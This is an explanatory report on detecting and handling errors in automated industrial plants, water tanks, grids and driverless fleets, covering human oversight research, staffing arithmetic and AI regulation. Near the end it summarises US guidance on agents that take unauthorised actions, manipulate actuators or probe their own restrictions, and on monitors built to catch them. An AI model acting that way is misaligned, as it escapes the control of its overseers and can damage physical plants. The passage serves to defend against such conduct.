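An automatic response to a suspected cyberattack can also cause harm by interrupting a healthy plant. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent that decides when to restart equipment. They built a software copy of an industrial network with three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks, and collected traffic from it over 14 days. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six packet counts and then does nothing, resets one supervisory computer, resets one tank's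 control process, or resets everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its passwords and network address, which removes an intruder but can briefly interrupt operations.

The agent learned by trying to keep its total penalty low. Resetting a computer adds 2, resetting a tank process adds 3, and every 30 seconds that the intruder controls a tank process adds 10. Each stage of a break-in also adds a smaller penalty. Against three kinds of simulated attacker, the best version of the agent did nearly as well as one that had full information about the attack.

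How likely an attack must be to justify a reset depends on the harm each choice could do. Le and Stadler also tested a simple rule that resets a tank process when the expected penalty for leaving it alone exceeds the penalty for a reset. With a penalty of 10 for leaving an attack alone and 3 for a reset, the rule resets the tank once the probability of an attack passes 30%, so up to seven in ten of those resets could hit a healthy tank. If the reset penalty were 8, the rule would wait for 80%. The right threshold depends on the plant and the moment. A one-minute reboot hardly matters to a tank with a 500-second budget, but it would crash a drone.

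The agent is not ready to run a real plant. Le and Stadler had not yet included operational safety, which limits what a defender may do, and they tested the agent only in episodes with an attacker present. A real plant may go years without an attacker, so by the base-rate arithmetic for rare events, most of the agent's resets there could be unnecessary. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the best version also relies on a model of how the attacker behaves. A real intruder may behave differently.

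### Plants that cannot simply stop

Automatic intervention is easiest to justify where stopping is safe. Sha and colleagues intended the fallback controller for plants that are not fail-safe, meaning they can cause damage when something breaks, so the fallback has to keep controlling them. Hobbs and colleagues note that cars and vertical-landing aircraft can come to rest in a safe place, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit.

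| System | Possible fallback | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Brake and stop | The place where it stops must be safe |
| Drone that can hover | Land | It needs clear ground and enough battery |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circle at a safe height | Fuel |
| Oil pipeline | Stop the pumps and close the valves | Lost deliveries |
| Power grid | Cut off some customers | Those customers lose power at once |

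A power grid has no harmless way to stop, because shutting it down causes the blackout that operators are trying to prevent. The fallback is to cut power to some customers early to avoid a larger loss. Doing this around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the 2003 cascade, but after a false alarm it would have blacked out those customers unnecessarily. An automatic system therefore needs stronger evidence to cut power on a grid than to shut down a pipeline, and it often has less time to collect that evidence.

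The water tank is between these cases. Closing the inlet prevents an overflow, but if customers keep drawing 6 cubic metres an hour, a tank filled to 2.5 metres will empty in just over four hours. If the fault is a leak, the tank will empty even sooner.

The designer also has to specify when the main controller resumes control of the plant. If it does so as soon as the level drops below 2.5 metres, the system may switch back and forth all night, which wears out the valve. Hobbs and colleagues describe latching, in which the fallback keeps control until a separate condition holds. That condition can be a person's approval, but at a remote site the fallback may then have to run the plant for days.

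A pair of float switches wired directly to the inlet valve is a better fallback for an unattended tank than a closed valve. The switches open the valve when the water falls to 1 metre and close it when the water reaches 2 metres. They control the level less smoothly than the neural network would, but they can keep the water running until a technician arrives, and they do not depend on the level sensor that may have caused the problem.

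## Do human operators catch what automatic monitors miss?

A person can catch an error that a monitor misses by checking something the monitor does not measure, such as the water in a treatment plant. Whether people do this depends on how closely they watch and how well they know the plant, and automation tends to weaken both their attention and their knowledge.

### What automation leaves to people

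The classic argument, from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates every task that can be specified. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators did it smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot in both directions. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may therefore perform like a beginner. If the tank's neural network fails and she takes over the pump, she may run it too fast and then too slow, making the level fall too far and then rise too far. She can't tell whether the fault or her own handling is causing the swings. She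 also needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades. Bainbridge argues that they learn it by controlling the plant and seeing the results, and that they forget what they rarely use. In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. She reported a concern that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

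An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for that preparation.

Watching the automation is also hard. Bainbridge says that nobody can effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm is needed. But somebody still has to notice when the alarm system fails, and people stop checking equipment that has worked for a long time. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because they can copy numbers without taking them in.

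Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so an operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough for this check if it was not good enough to run the process.

Bainbridge supports many of the steps in her argument with other researchers' studies but does not measure how often operators fail. If she is right, owners may have to spend the most on training at the plants where operators are needed least often.

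### How long attention lasts

The half-hour limit goes back to the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied lapses of attention for the Royal Air Force and published his results in 1948. His subjects spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one each second. About 12 times every half hour, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and they had to report it. Their accuracy dropped by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

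A 10% drop is much milder than Bainbridge's wording suggests. But Mackworth's subjects saw about 24 signals an hour, while an operator at a reliable plant might see one real error a year, so the experiment doesn't show how well people watch for something that rare.

People also watch less carefully when an automatic system is monitoring too. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, using 40 people and a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In each of four half-hour sessions, the subjects steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions it missed.

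For some subjects, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, subjects with a constant detection rate were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions the routine missed. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute this to complacency.

When monitoring was the subjects' only task, they caught the misses very efficiently, regardless of how the routine behaved. Competing work therefore seems to be a large part of the problem. This suggests that a dedicated watcher would do better than an operator with other duties, at least during a half-hour session with frequent malfunctions.

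Drivers who supervise a partly automated car face a similar task outside the laboratory. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies found partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. A remote supervisor may do worse than a driver in the car, because the driver can feel the car move.

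### Does more automation make recovery harder?

Researchers use the term "lumberjack effect" for the prediction that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. At a low degree of automation, the computer might only gather information, while at higher degrees it also analyses the information, chooses an action and carries it out.

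The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the degrees of automation and people's performance, then calculated how well the two rankings matched on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation | Experiments |
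|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | −0.34 | 9 |

These numbers measure how consistently performance rose or fell with automation, not how much it changed. In five of the nine experiments on taking over, more automation made people worse at it, and in the other four it had little or no such effect.

Performance after a failure seemed to suffer most when the computer went from analysing information to choosing the action. The correlation between this change and performance was −0.90, but it comes from only two experiments. The pattern fits Bainbridge's argument, since operators who still choose the actions get some practice at choosing them.

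Most of the subjects were students, so the effect may not apply to professionals. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews received different amounts of computer help with carrying out procedures in different trials. More automation improved the crews' awareness of the situation and did not measurably harm their handling of failures.

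Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, for several reasons:

- The failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close. The computer that helped the crews kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself fails.
- The awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important. It did not measure whether they knew the current values.
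- Each condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of touch with the process as automation increased.

The strongest objection concerns what failed, and it narrows the disagreement. The nuclear study is somewhat reassuring about faults in a plant whose automation still works, but it offers little reassurance about automation that fails silently, which matters most for undetected errors. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect remains an open question in real workplaces.

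Another study of complex control work, *Impact of Automation* by Balfe et al., also found benefits from automation. People reported less workload as automation increased, during both disruptions and normal running. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. Balfe et al. add that a middle level may bring much of the benefit at lower cost.

Studies with professional operators are scarce, partly because few people hold the required licences. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three large experiments to develop a way of studying control-room tasks with novices.

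### What people can add

In July 1989, an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa and cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots without working flight controls. No checklist covered this, because the designers had thought it practically impossible to lose all three systems. The crew, helped by an instructor who was aboard as a passenger, steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. Of the 296 people on the aircraft, 184 survived the crash landing.

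A fallback controller designed for the failures on a checklist would have had no suitable response. But the case is famous because the crew's improvisation worked, so it cannot show how often improvisation works. It is also evidence about recovery more than detection, since the crew knew at once that something was badly wrong.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes treating variation in how people work as a weakness to be removed through training, procedures, design and automation. It argues that few of those measures would work unless people adapted them to circumstances. Bainbridge similarly argues that written procedures cannot cover every event, so plants train operators to follow instructions but rely on their intelligence in other situations.

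People can also use information that isn't in the monitored data. A technician can smell gas, hear a worn bearing or remember that contractors are working on a pipe today. At Marshall, a phone call from someone who had seen oil on the ground finally ended the pumping.

Survey data suggest that human operators contribute substantially to detecting cyber incidents. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that operators noticed 20% of the incidents that industrial organisations reported for the past year. Monitoring tools built for operational technology found 38%, and tools at the edge of the office network found 31%. The figures come from an annual survey by SANS, a company that sells security training. Several of the survey's sponsors sell monitoring tools.

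These are shares of the incidents that somebody found, so they are not detection rates. Operators may also have noticed some incidents where no tool was in place to catch them. In the previous year's survey, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), only 49% of respondents reported having any detection tools specific to operational technology, and only 18% said such tools fully or largely covered their remote sites, where people are also least likely to be present.

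Bainbridge concludes that people are impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed, but that time pressure makes them less effective. People can therefore help more with slow errors, which leave time to telephone a colleague, compare old records and send someone to look.

### Two chances to catch an error

Suppose a plant has 1,000 errors over many years. The monitor misses 10% of them, or 100. An operator who checks the plant for herself misses 30%. If her misses are unrelated to the monitor's, she also misses 30 of those 100, so the share that escapes both is

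0.10 × 0.30 = 3%

To catch errors that the monitor misses, the operator has to check the plant even when no alarm has sounded. If she looks only after an alarm, she can save the owner money by filtering out false alarms, but she never sees the 100 errors that the monitor missed.

The operator can increase the number of uncorrected errors, though. If the plant takes no action until she confirms an alarm, and she wrongly dismisses 30% of the 900 real alarms, another 270 errors go uncorrected. Together with the 100 the monitor missed, that makes 370, nearly four times as many as with the monitor alone. The control-room staff at Marshall also wrongly dismissed real alarms.

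Shared sensors also weaken the protection. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 errors, such as contaminated water in the tank, leave no trace in the readings. If the operator sees only the readings that the monitor uses, both miss all 80. Her overall miss rate is still 30%, so she misses 220 of the 920 visible errors, or about 24%. The monitor misses 20 visible errors and she misses about 5 of those, so about 85 errors go undetected by both.

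| What the operator does | Errors missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (monitor alone) | 100 |
| Checks everything, with misses unrelated to the monitor's | 30 |
| Checks everything, but from the same readings | 85 |
| Looks only after an alarm and never dismisses a real one | 100 |
| Must confirm each alarm, and dismisses 30% of the real ones | 370 |

An operator's value as a second check depends on how often she catches errors that the monitor missed. Those errors are likely to be harder to detect than average, so a miss rate measured on all errors is probably too low.

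Complacency can cancel out improvements to the monitor. Suppose a new monitor misses 5% of errors instead of 10%, but the operator relies on it more and her own miss rate doubles from 30% to 60%. The combined miss rate is still 3%. The doubling is hypothetical, but Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment gives reason to expect some increase.

An owner can make the operator's checks more independent of the automatic monitor's by giving the operator different information. For this reason, a technician who checks fluid levels with a dipstick and collects samples by hand is valuable, even if he misses many errors that the monitor catches.

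### Three operators for fifty cars

A fleet owner might instead have a few people supervise many machines remotely. Suppose each of 50 driverless cars asks for help once an hour and each request takes two minutes. That is 100 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy about 1.7 operators on average.

Two operators would not be enough in practice, because requests arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. Erlang C, the standard formula for call centres, estimates the waits. It assumes that requests arrive independently and vary widely in length.

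| Operators on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, including requests answered at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 | 30% | 27 seconds |
| 4 | 10% | 5 seconds |

Three operators might be enough if a stopped car can safely stay where it is. Keeping three on duty around the clock takes about 13 people working 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays and sickness.

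These figures still leave out peaks in requests that involve every car at once. A power cut that turns off the traffic lights might make each running car request help every 20 minutes instead of every hour. Four operators can answer 120 requests an hour between them, enough to keep at most 40 cars running. On average, at least ten of the 50 cars would be standing still, possibly in traffic. No affordable number of operators can cover every peak, so the cars need a safe way to wait.

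Answering requests is also different from watching for errors. After answering requests, three operators have a combined 80 minutes left each hour, or 1.6 minutes per car. Even if they spent all of it watching, they would see less than 3% of each car's driving. They would almost certainly miss a car that drove past a school bus with high confidence and sent no request.

Operators' answers can also be wrong. At an error rate of 1%, operators who handle 50 requests an hour would give one wrong answer every two hours on average. Some of those mistakes would be harmless, and the car's own checks might catch others.

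An outsider would need to know how often a real fleet's cars ask for help, how long they wait and how often the answer is wrong to judge the fleet. The public record on Waymo's school-bus violations includes one documented wrong answer but has too little information to make that judgment.

### Could anyone run the plant by hand?

When an industrial plant's automation fails or its owner stops trusting it, the last resort is often to run the plant by hand. Few organisations are confident they could do so for long. In a survey by SANS (2026), 15% of respondents said their critical operations were fully capable of running by hand for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said theirs were partially capable, and 40% did not know.

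Hinton reports that 696 industrial security professionals took part in the SANS survey. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) gives the same 15% figure, but both articles rely on that survey, so they do not confirm the result independently.

The 15% measures respondents' confidence, because nobody tested the plants. The true share could be lower if some respondents have never tried it, or higher if security specialists do not know what the operators at their own sites can do. The 40% who did not know may be more worrying, since those organisations may have nobody who has checked.

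Senior executives were more confident than these specialists. In a separate, smaller SANS survey, every executive who answered expected production to continue if an attacker took over the company's office IT. Hinton reports that 62% expected it to continue for a time on manual controls and 38% expected it to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems. SANS does not give the number of executives and asked them a different question, so the results are not directly comparable.

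Earlier surveys do not show whether manual capability is declining. In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running their control systems in a reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident. A plant could have such a plan and still be unable to follow it for two days. In 2025, Christopher found that only a third of respondents tested or simulated recovery of their operational technology, and that 16% never formally tested their plans for keeping operations going, the same share as in the 2026 survey.

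Running by hand for two days depends partly on having enough staff. Suppose a water utility has 20 unattended sites and each needs one person at the pump day and night. With 12-hour shifts, it needs 40 people who know the equipment. To continue indefinitely on 40-hour weeks, it needs 84. A utility that automated those sites to save labour probably has fewer than 40, however skilled its remaining staff are.

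### Keeping people able to help

**Manual practice** is Bainbridge's most direct remedy. She suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. In the tank example, an operator could run the pump by hand for 20 minutes while the float switches remain active to prevent an overflow.

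No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. A 20-minute drill at one pump also doesn't show whether the utility has enough staff to operate 20 sites for two days.

**Adaptive automation** adjusts how much work the computer does as conditions change. Bainbridge describes an experiment by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where conditions were more complicated. This suggests that the computer should do more when people are busy and less when they are not, which would also keep them in practice.

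Handovers are difficult because people take time to switch from watching to controlling, and they need to know which tasks are theirs at any moment. Bainbridge also cites an observation that people let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy, which is close to the opposite of what a designer would want.

Better alarm design can help operators notice errors without having to pay constant attention. Bainbridge recommends alarms that monitor other alarms, and warns that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. She also argues that automatic systems should fail obviously, so a controller should report when it is compensating for something unusual. For the leaking tank, the screen could show the pump's speed beside the speed that the inflow would normally require.

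She also supports a proposal to wire the displays for the most important readings directly to the instruments, so that operators can still see them when the computer fails. Direct wiring would give operators some protection against a fault in the software that the monitor depends on, but not against a faulty sensor.

Planted test faults give operators more to detect. Software could occasionally show a simulated leak on the screen, record whether the operator responds, and then reveal that it was a test. In airport baggage screening, software similarly inserts fake weapons into X-ray images.

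Bainbridge warns against making the computer fail more often, because operators will stop trusting it. She cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A planted fault avoids some of this if it changes only the display and the automation keeps working. But if a plant runs one such test per shift and has one real error a year, more than 99.9% of the faults that operators see will be tests. They may then treat the real one as a test too, so the required response should be the same for both until the software reveals which it was.

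Tests also let the owner measure the operators' miss rate. If operators miss 30 of 100 planted faults, their true miss rate for faults of that kind is probably between 22% and 40%. To find out whether operators add anything to the monitor, the owner should plant faults that the monitor is known to miss and count how many the operators catch.

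## Should real-time monitoring be required, and what do governments ask for?

In 1996, the United States made on-board diagnostics mandatory in cars (Furrer, *Cyber–Physical Systems*, 2026). These systems monitor the car for faults and light a warning lamp on the dashboard. Car makers could comply because they knew which faults to check for. A general monitoring requirement for cyber-physical systems would also have to cover errors that nobody listed in advance.

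### The case for requiring it

Furrer begins with the "impossibility statement" that however careful the developers are, the system they deliver contains hidden weaknesses. Some come from third-party software, faulty development tools or poor training data. Others appear only in operation, when parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. Furrer concludes that monitoring, with an automatic response, is the last defence before an accident.

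A simple calculation supports the premise. If failures occur at random, an owner needs about 30 years of testing without a dangerous failure to be 95% sure that a controller fails dangerously less than once in ten years on average. A thousand identical tanks could log those 30 years in 11 days, but all in the same season, so an error that occurs only in a dry summer could go undetected.

The premise alone is not enough to support the conclusion, though, because a system may have hidden flaws that a monitor cannot find. The monitor is also software, so the impossibility statement applies to it too. Furrer's paper is conceptual. Its two worked examples, collision avoidance for ships and intrusion detection on a military data bus, are not experiments and give no detection rates.

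Advocates also argue that monitoring can detect a fault sooner than a site visit would. A tank overflows 100 minutes after its pump fails, while a technician who visits once a week would arrive, on average, three and a half days after the pump failed. At an unattended site, there may be no other way to notice a problem, as at the Norwegian dam, where the valve stood open for about four hours.

Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, makes the security case for monitoring. He runs Dragos, a company that sells it. Lee argues that boards and investors are pushing AI into control loops faster than owners can test it, while intruders are learning how the plants work. He reports that one group, which he calls KAMACITE, spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure. Many owners cannot work out what happened after an incident because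 they never recorded the data.

Lee's main figure, from his own company's report, is that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 across the industry. Organisations that can afford comprehensive monitoring probably also have more security staff, so the monitoring may explain only part of the gap. Ransomware also differs from a drifting sensor, and five days is 72 times as long as the tank takes to overflow.

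His point about records is stronger. A recording raises no false alarms, and people can search it later for errors that nobody knew to look for. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded errors of this kind by Waymo's cars. Requiring owners to keep good records is therefore easier to defend than requiring them to raise alarms in real time, although people would review the records too late to stop an overflow.

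### Objections and replies

One objection to requiring monitoring is that it could give owners false reassurance. CISA and its partners warn in their 2025 guidance that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A legal requirement could make this overreliance worse, because an owner who has passed an inspection may treat the certificate, as well as the lack of alarms, as a sign that the system is safe. Furrer answers that monitoring comes after every reasonable effort to remove flaws and does not replace it. Lee likewise tells owners to keep the ability to run without AI. Both replies describe what a careful owner would do, but a legal requirement matters most for owners who are less careful.

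The number of alarms is a more practical problem. The agencies note that false alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns and even safety incidents. Urbina and colleagues' CUSUM setting gives a false alarm every 170 minutes, which would add up to about 170 a day across a utility with 20 sites.

Furrer proposes letting several detectors vote. If three detectors each have a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, a majority vote cuts those chances to 0.03% and 2.8%. These figures hold only if the detectors' errors are independent, which is unlikely if all three read the same sensor.

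Another reply, from Eserjose (2026) in *Operational Resilience in the Age of AI*, is that AI can compare operational signals at machine speed and judge the intent behind a change. Software might, for example, match an open drain valve to the day's maintenance schedule, which would remove a kind of false alarm that a higher threshold does not. The article gives no figures for this claim and appeared in an outlet of Claroty, a security vendor. If a large language model dismisses an alarm at a site with no operator, it is making a safety decision, and the agencies say such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

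A monitor needs plant data, and if it runs in a vendor's cloud, sending that data may connect the plant to the internet for the first time. The agencies warn about these new attack paths and about central stores of plant data, which can help an intruder plan a more precise attack. Furrer concedes that a monitoring layer enlarges the attack surface and that tools for attacking AI systems are readily available.

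The agencies' remedy is to send data out of the plant through a one-way link, so that nothing can come back in. This works well for a monitor that only informs people, but a monitor outside the plant could not close the tank's inlet valve through that link. An unattended site would need both a small local check that controls the valve and a more elaborate detector outside that can only send a technician.

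Cost weighs most on small utilities. Suppose a utility has 20 sites and each false alarm leads to a wasted trip that costs $200. One false alarm a month at each site would cost the utility $48,000 a year, while one a year at each site would cost $4,000. Older equipment adds to the cost. According to ThreatCluster's *CISA Releases Guidance to Enhance OT Security Amid Cost and Complexity Barriers* (2026), CISA named cost, complexity and legacy design as obstacles to secure communication in water, transport and energy systems. Without secure communication, a monitor the owner has paid for could be receiving forged messages.

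The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, including better public funding for operators that lack resources (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. A subsidy would help a small utility buy a monitor, but it would still need someone to respond to the alarms.

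Critics of a general requirement can also argue that the money would do more good if spent on hardwired interlocks, spare instruments or simpler controllers. Some official advice is close to this view. The 2025 guidance tells owners to check whether an established technology meets their needs before they buy AI. CISA's CI Fortify programme prepares plants to keep running after an attack has cut off remote monitoring and control. The agency's Matthew Rogers says in DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026) that the programme is about what to do when cybersecurity fails.

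For the tank, the critics are mostly right. A float switch wired to the inlet valve prevents an overflow whatever the cause. But an interlock like this works only if someone can state the danger as a physical limit and there is a safe action to take. Neither condition holds for contaminated water that looks normal to every instrument. An interlock also leaves no explanation of why it tripped, so Lee's records are useful for that. An owner with a small budget should probably buy the interlock first, then a second gauge, and only then a learned detector.

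### Which official texts bind

Most of what governments have published is advice. CISA and eight partner agencies issued principles for AI in operational technology in December 2025, and NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) in October 2026. The EU's AI Act is law, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, amended it before its main duties for infrastructure took effect. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates.

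| Text | Whom it addresses | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in operational technology | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | No | Published December 2025 |
| US incident-readiness practices | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, and possibly those that deploy them | No | Published October 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties for critical infrastructure | Companies that supply or use AI safety components | Yes | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
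| AI Act, high-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Mainly manufacturers | Yes | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

None of these texts requires a water utility to install an anomaly monitor. For the US grid, CIP-015, a standard from the grid reliability body NERC, requires owners of the more important control systems to monitor traffic inside their networks, and NERC is phasing it in. Such monitoring may catch an intruder's messages but would miss a worn sensor that sends wrong readings in otherwise normal messages.

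### The joint guidance of December 2025

The agencies say every action in the document is voluntary. The companies that contributed to it include BP and several that sell monitoring products, such as Darktrace and Nozomi Networks.

The agencies hold people ultimately responsible for safety. Where AI changes the control logic, they want owners to add points where a person has to step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state. They also suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses. At an unattended site, though, the plant waits at each of these points until somebody responds.

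On anomaly detection, the agencies ask owners to set safe operating bounds, log the AI's inputs and outputs, and know how false alarms compare with the base rate of real events. Few official documents mention the base rate. But an owner can rarely measure a monitor's performance from real events. If one event occurs each year and the monitor catches nine of them in ten years, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Testing the monitor with planted faults would let the owner estimate that rate sooner.

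The agencies also say that safety thresholds can shift from fixed set points to anomaly detection as an owner's processes mature. Removing the fixed limits would make the plant less safe, because an engineer can verify an alarm set at 2.5 metres, while a learned baseline can drift with the error and fail to detect it.

To handle drift, the guidance recommends regularly updating models with new data. This can backfire when the model is the anomaly monitor. In Shi and colleagues' tests, updating made some detectors work again but left others missing nearly every moment when an attack was under way. An owner needs to know which kind of detector the plant has, but the guidance gives no test for telling them apart.

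The advice on failsafes is easier to follow. Owners should set performance levels below which the plant reverts to conventional automation or manual control, and plan how to bypass the AI altogether. An engineer can test both the fallback and the bypass in an afternoon. Conventional automation is the safer fallback for most sites, since few owners are confident they can run the plant by hand for long.

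### The EU AI Act

The Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The amended definition of a safety component covers AI meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and AI whose failure would endanger them.

The Act therefore regulates AI monitors but doesn't require anyone to have one. The European Commission's page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, lists an AI pressure sensor for drinking water as high-risk. A float switch is not AI, so it carries no duties under the Act, which gives a small utility another reason to choose a float switch.

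In the Commission's examples for power grids, AI that detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown is high-risk. AI that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not, provided that it is one precaution among several and an operator decides what to do. Two copies of the same program could therefore be classified differently, depending on the purpose the supplier declares. This gives suppliers a reason to describe a monitor as an aid to operators. That description would be hard to defend at an unattended site, which has no operator. AI used solely for cybersecurity monitoring is also not high-risk.

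It is less clear whether a learned controller counts as a safety component. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. But ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, part of the Act's introductory text, describes safety components as systems that the infrastructure does not need to function, and a plant does need its main controller. The articles carry more legal weight than the introduction, so a controller that could cause a dangerous failure is probably covered. The Commission's guidelines on this point are still in draft.

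For AI that does count, four sets of duties bear on monitoring:

- Under Article 12, the system must record events automatically.
- Under Article 14, suppliers must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to detect and deal with anomalies, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system, override it, and stop it in a safe state.
- Under Article 26, the organisation that uses it must assign trained people with the authority to act, monitor its operation, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
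- Under Articles 72 and 73, suppliers must track how it performs after sale and report serious incidents.

Article 14 requires human oversight, which people do badly. Subjects in Parasuraman and colleagues' study grew complacent even though their task included catching the automated routine's misses, so being aware of over-reliance is probably not enough to prevent it. The Act sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee and no deadline for a response, so assigning three operators to fifty machines might technically comply. No overseer can detect an error that leaves the readings unchanged. The requirement to stop in a safe state suits a tank or a car better than a power grid.

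Six months of logs may also be too short. Stuxnet went unnoticed for a year or more, and an owner who kept only the minimum would have deleted the record of its first months. The reporting duty also depends on someone noticing the error. A supplier must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure no later than two days after becoming aware of it, so an error that nobody notices never has to be reported.

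These duties largely don't apply to driverless cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves them to their own sectors' laws. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same group. The Commission must now write the high-risk requirements, including those on keeping logs and monitoring after sale, into the machinery rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

Suppliers still lack much of the detail they need. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the infrastructure duties apply. Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk AI and that the amendment only delayed the problem. The objection has some merit on human oversight,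 but the problem there is more that the Act relies on people staying vigilant than that it demands too much.

### The US practices of October 2026

The US agencies' ten practices concern what they call super intelligence agents. The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. One example is an agent manipulating physical actuators without authorisation. The agents they describe typically contain a generative model, so a reinforcement-learning controller like the one at the Fadhili gas plant probably falls outside the definition.

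The two practices that concern detection are monitoring for unexpected activity and validating and securing the monitors. The agencies also advise building ways to block or shut down an agent quickly, rehearsing incidents, and agreeing in advance on what counts as a near miss.

The most consequential advice for designing a monitor is to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses. A capable agent that probes its own restrictions behaves more like an intruder than a random fault, so a monitor's success against random faults is little evidence that it would catch the agent. The better measure is how much damage is possible without an alarm, which is the question Urbina and colleagues ask. It also makes sense to let the agent reach the valve only through a separate check, which fits the agencies' advice to give agents no more access than their task needs.

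Suppliers have already begun to apply the practices to industrial plants. Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* matches the practices to equipment inventories, anomaly detection and network visibility, all of which the company sells.

### A rule that an inspector could check

A law that only required real-time anomaly detection would be easy to satisfy and would achieve little. Even the four neural detectors that raised alarms for about 19 hours a day on SWaT would meet the requirement. Regulators also have no agreed method to write into law. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review about monitoring AI after deployment, and found gaps, open questions and repeated calls for guidance on how to do it.

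A rule could instead require the owner to show that dangerous conditions would be detected in time to prevent harm. The owner would list the dangerous conditions at the site and state, for each one, which instrument would reveal it, how long the plant has before harm occurs, and what would respond. At the tank, an inspector could open the inlet, stop the pump and time how long the valve takes to close, with the float switch as a backup. The list would show no instrument for detecting contaminated water, so the owner would have to buy one or justify relying on a weekly sample.

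Such a rule would miss any danger not on the list, so it should also require records to be kept for longer than six months. Complying would take a small utility a few days' work at each site, and the utility could still choose a float switch over a neural network. The inspector would have to repeat the test after software changes, because Waymo's cars began driving past school buses after an update.
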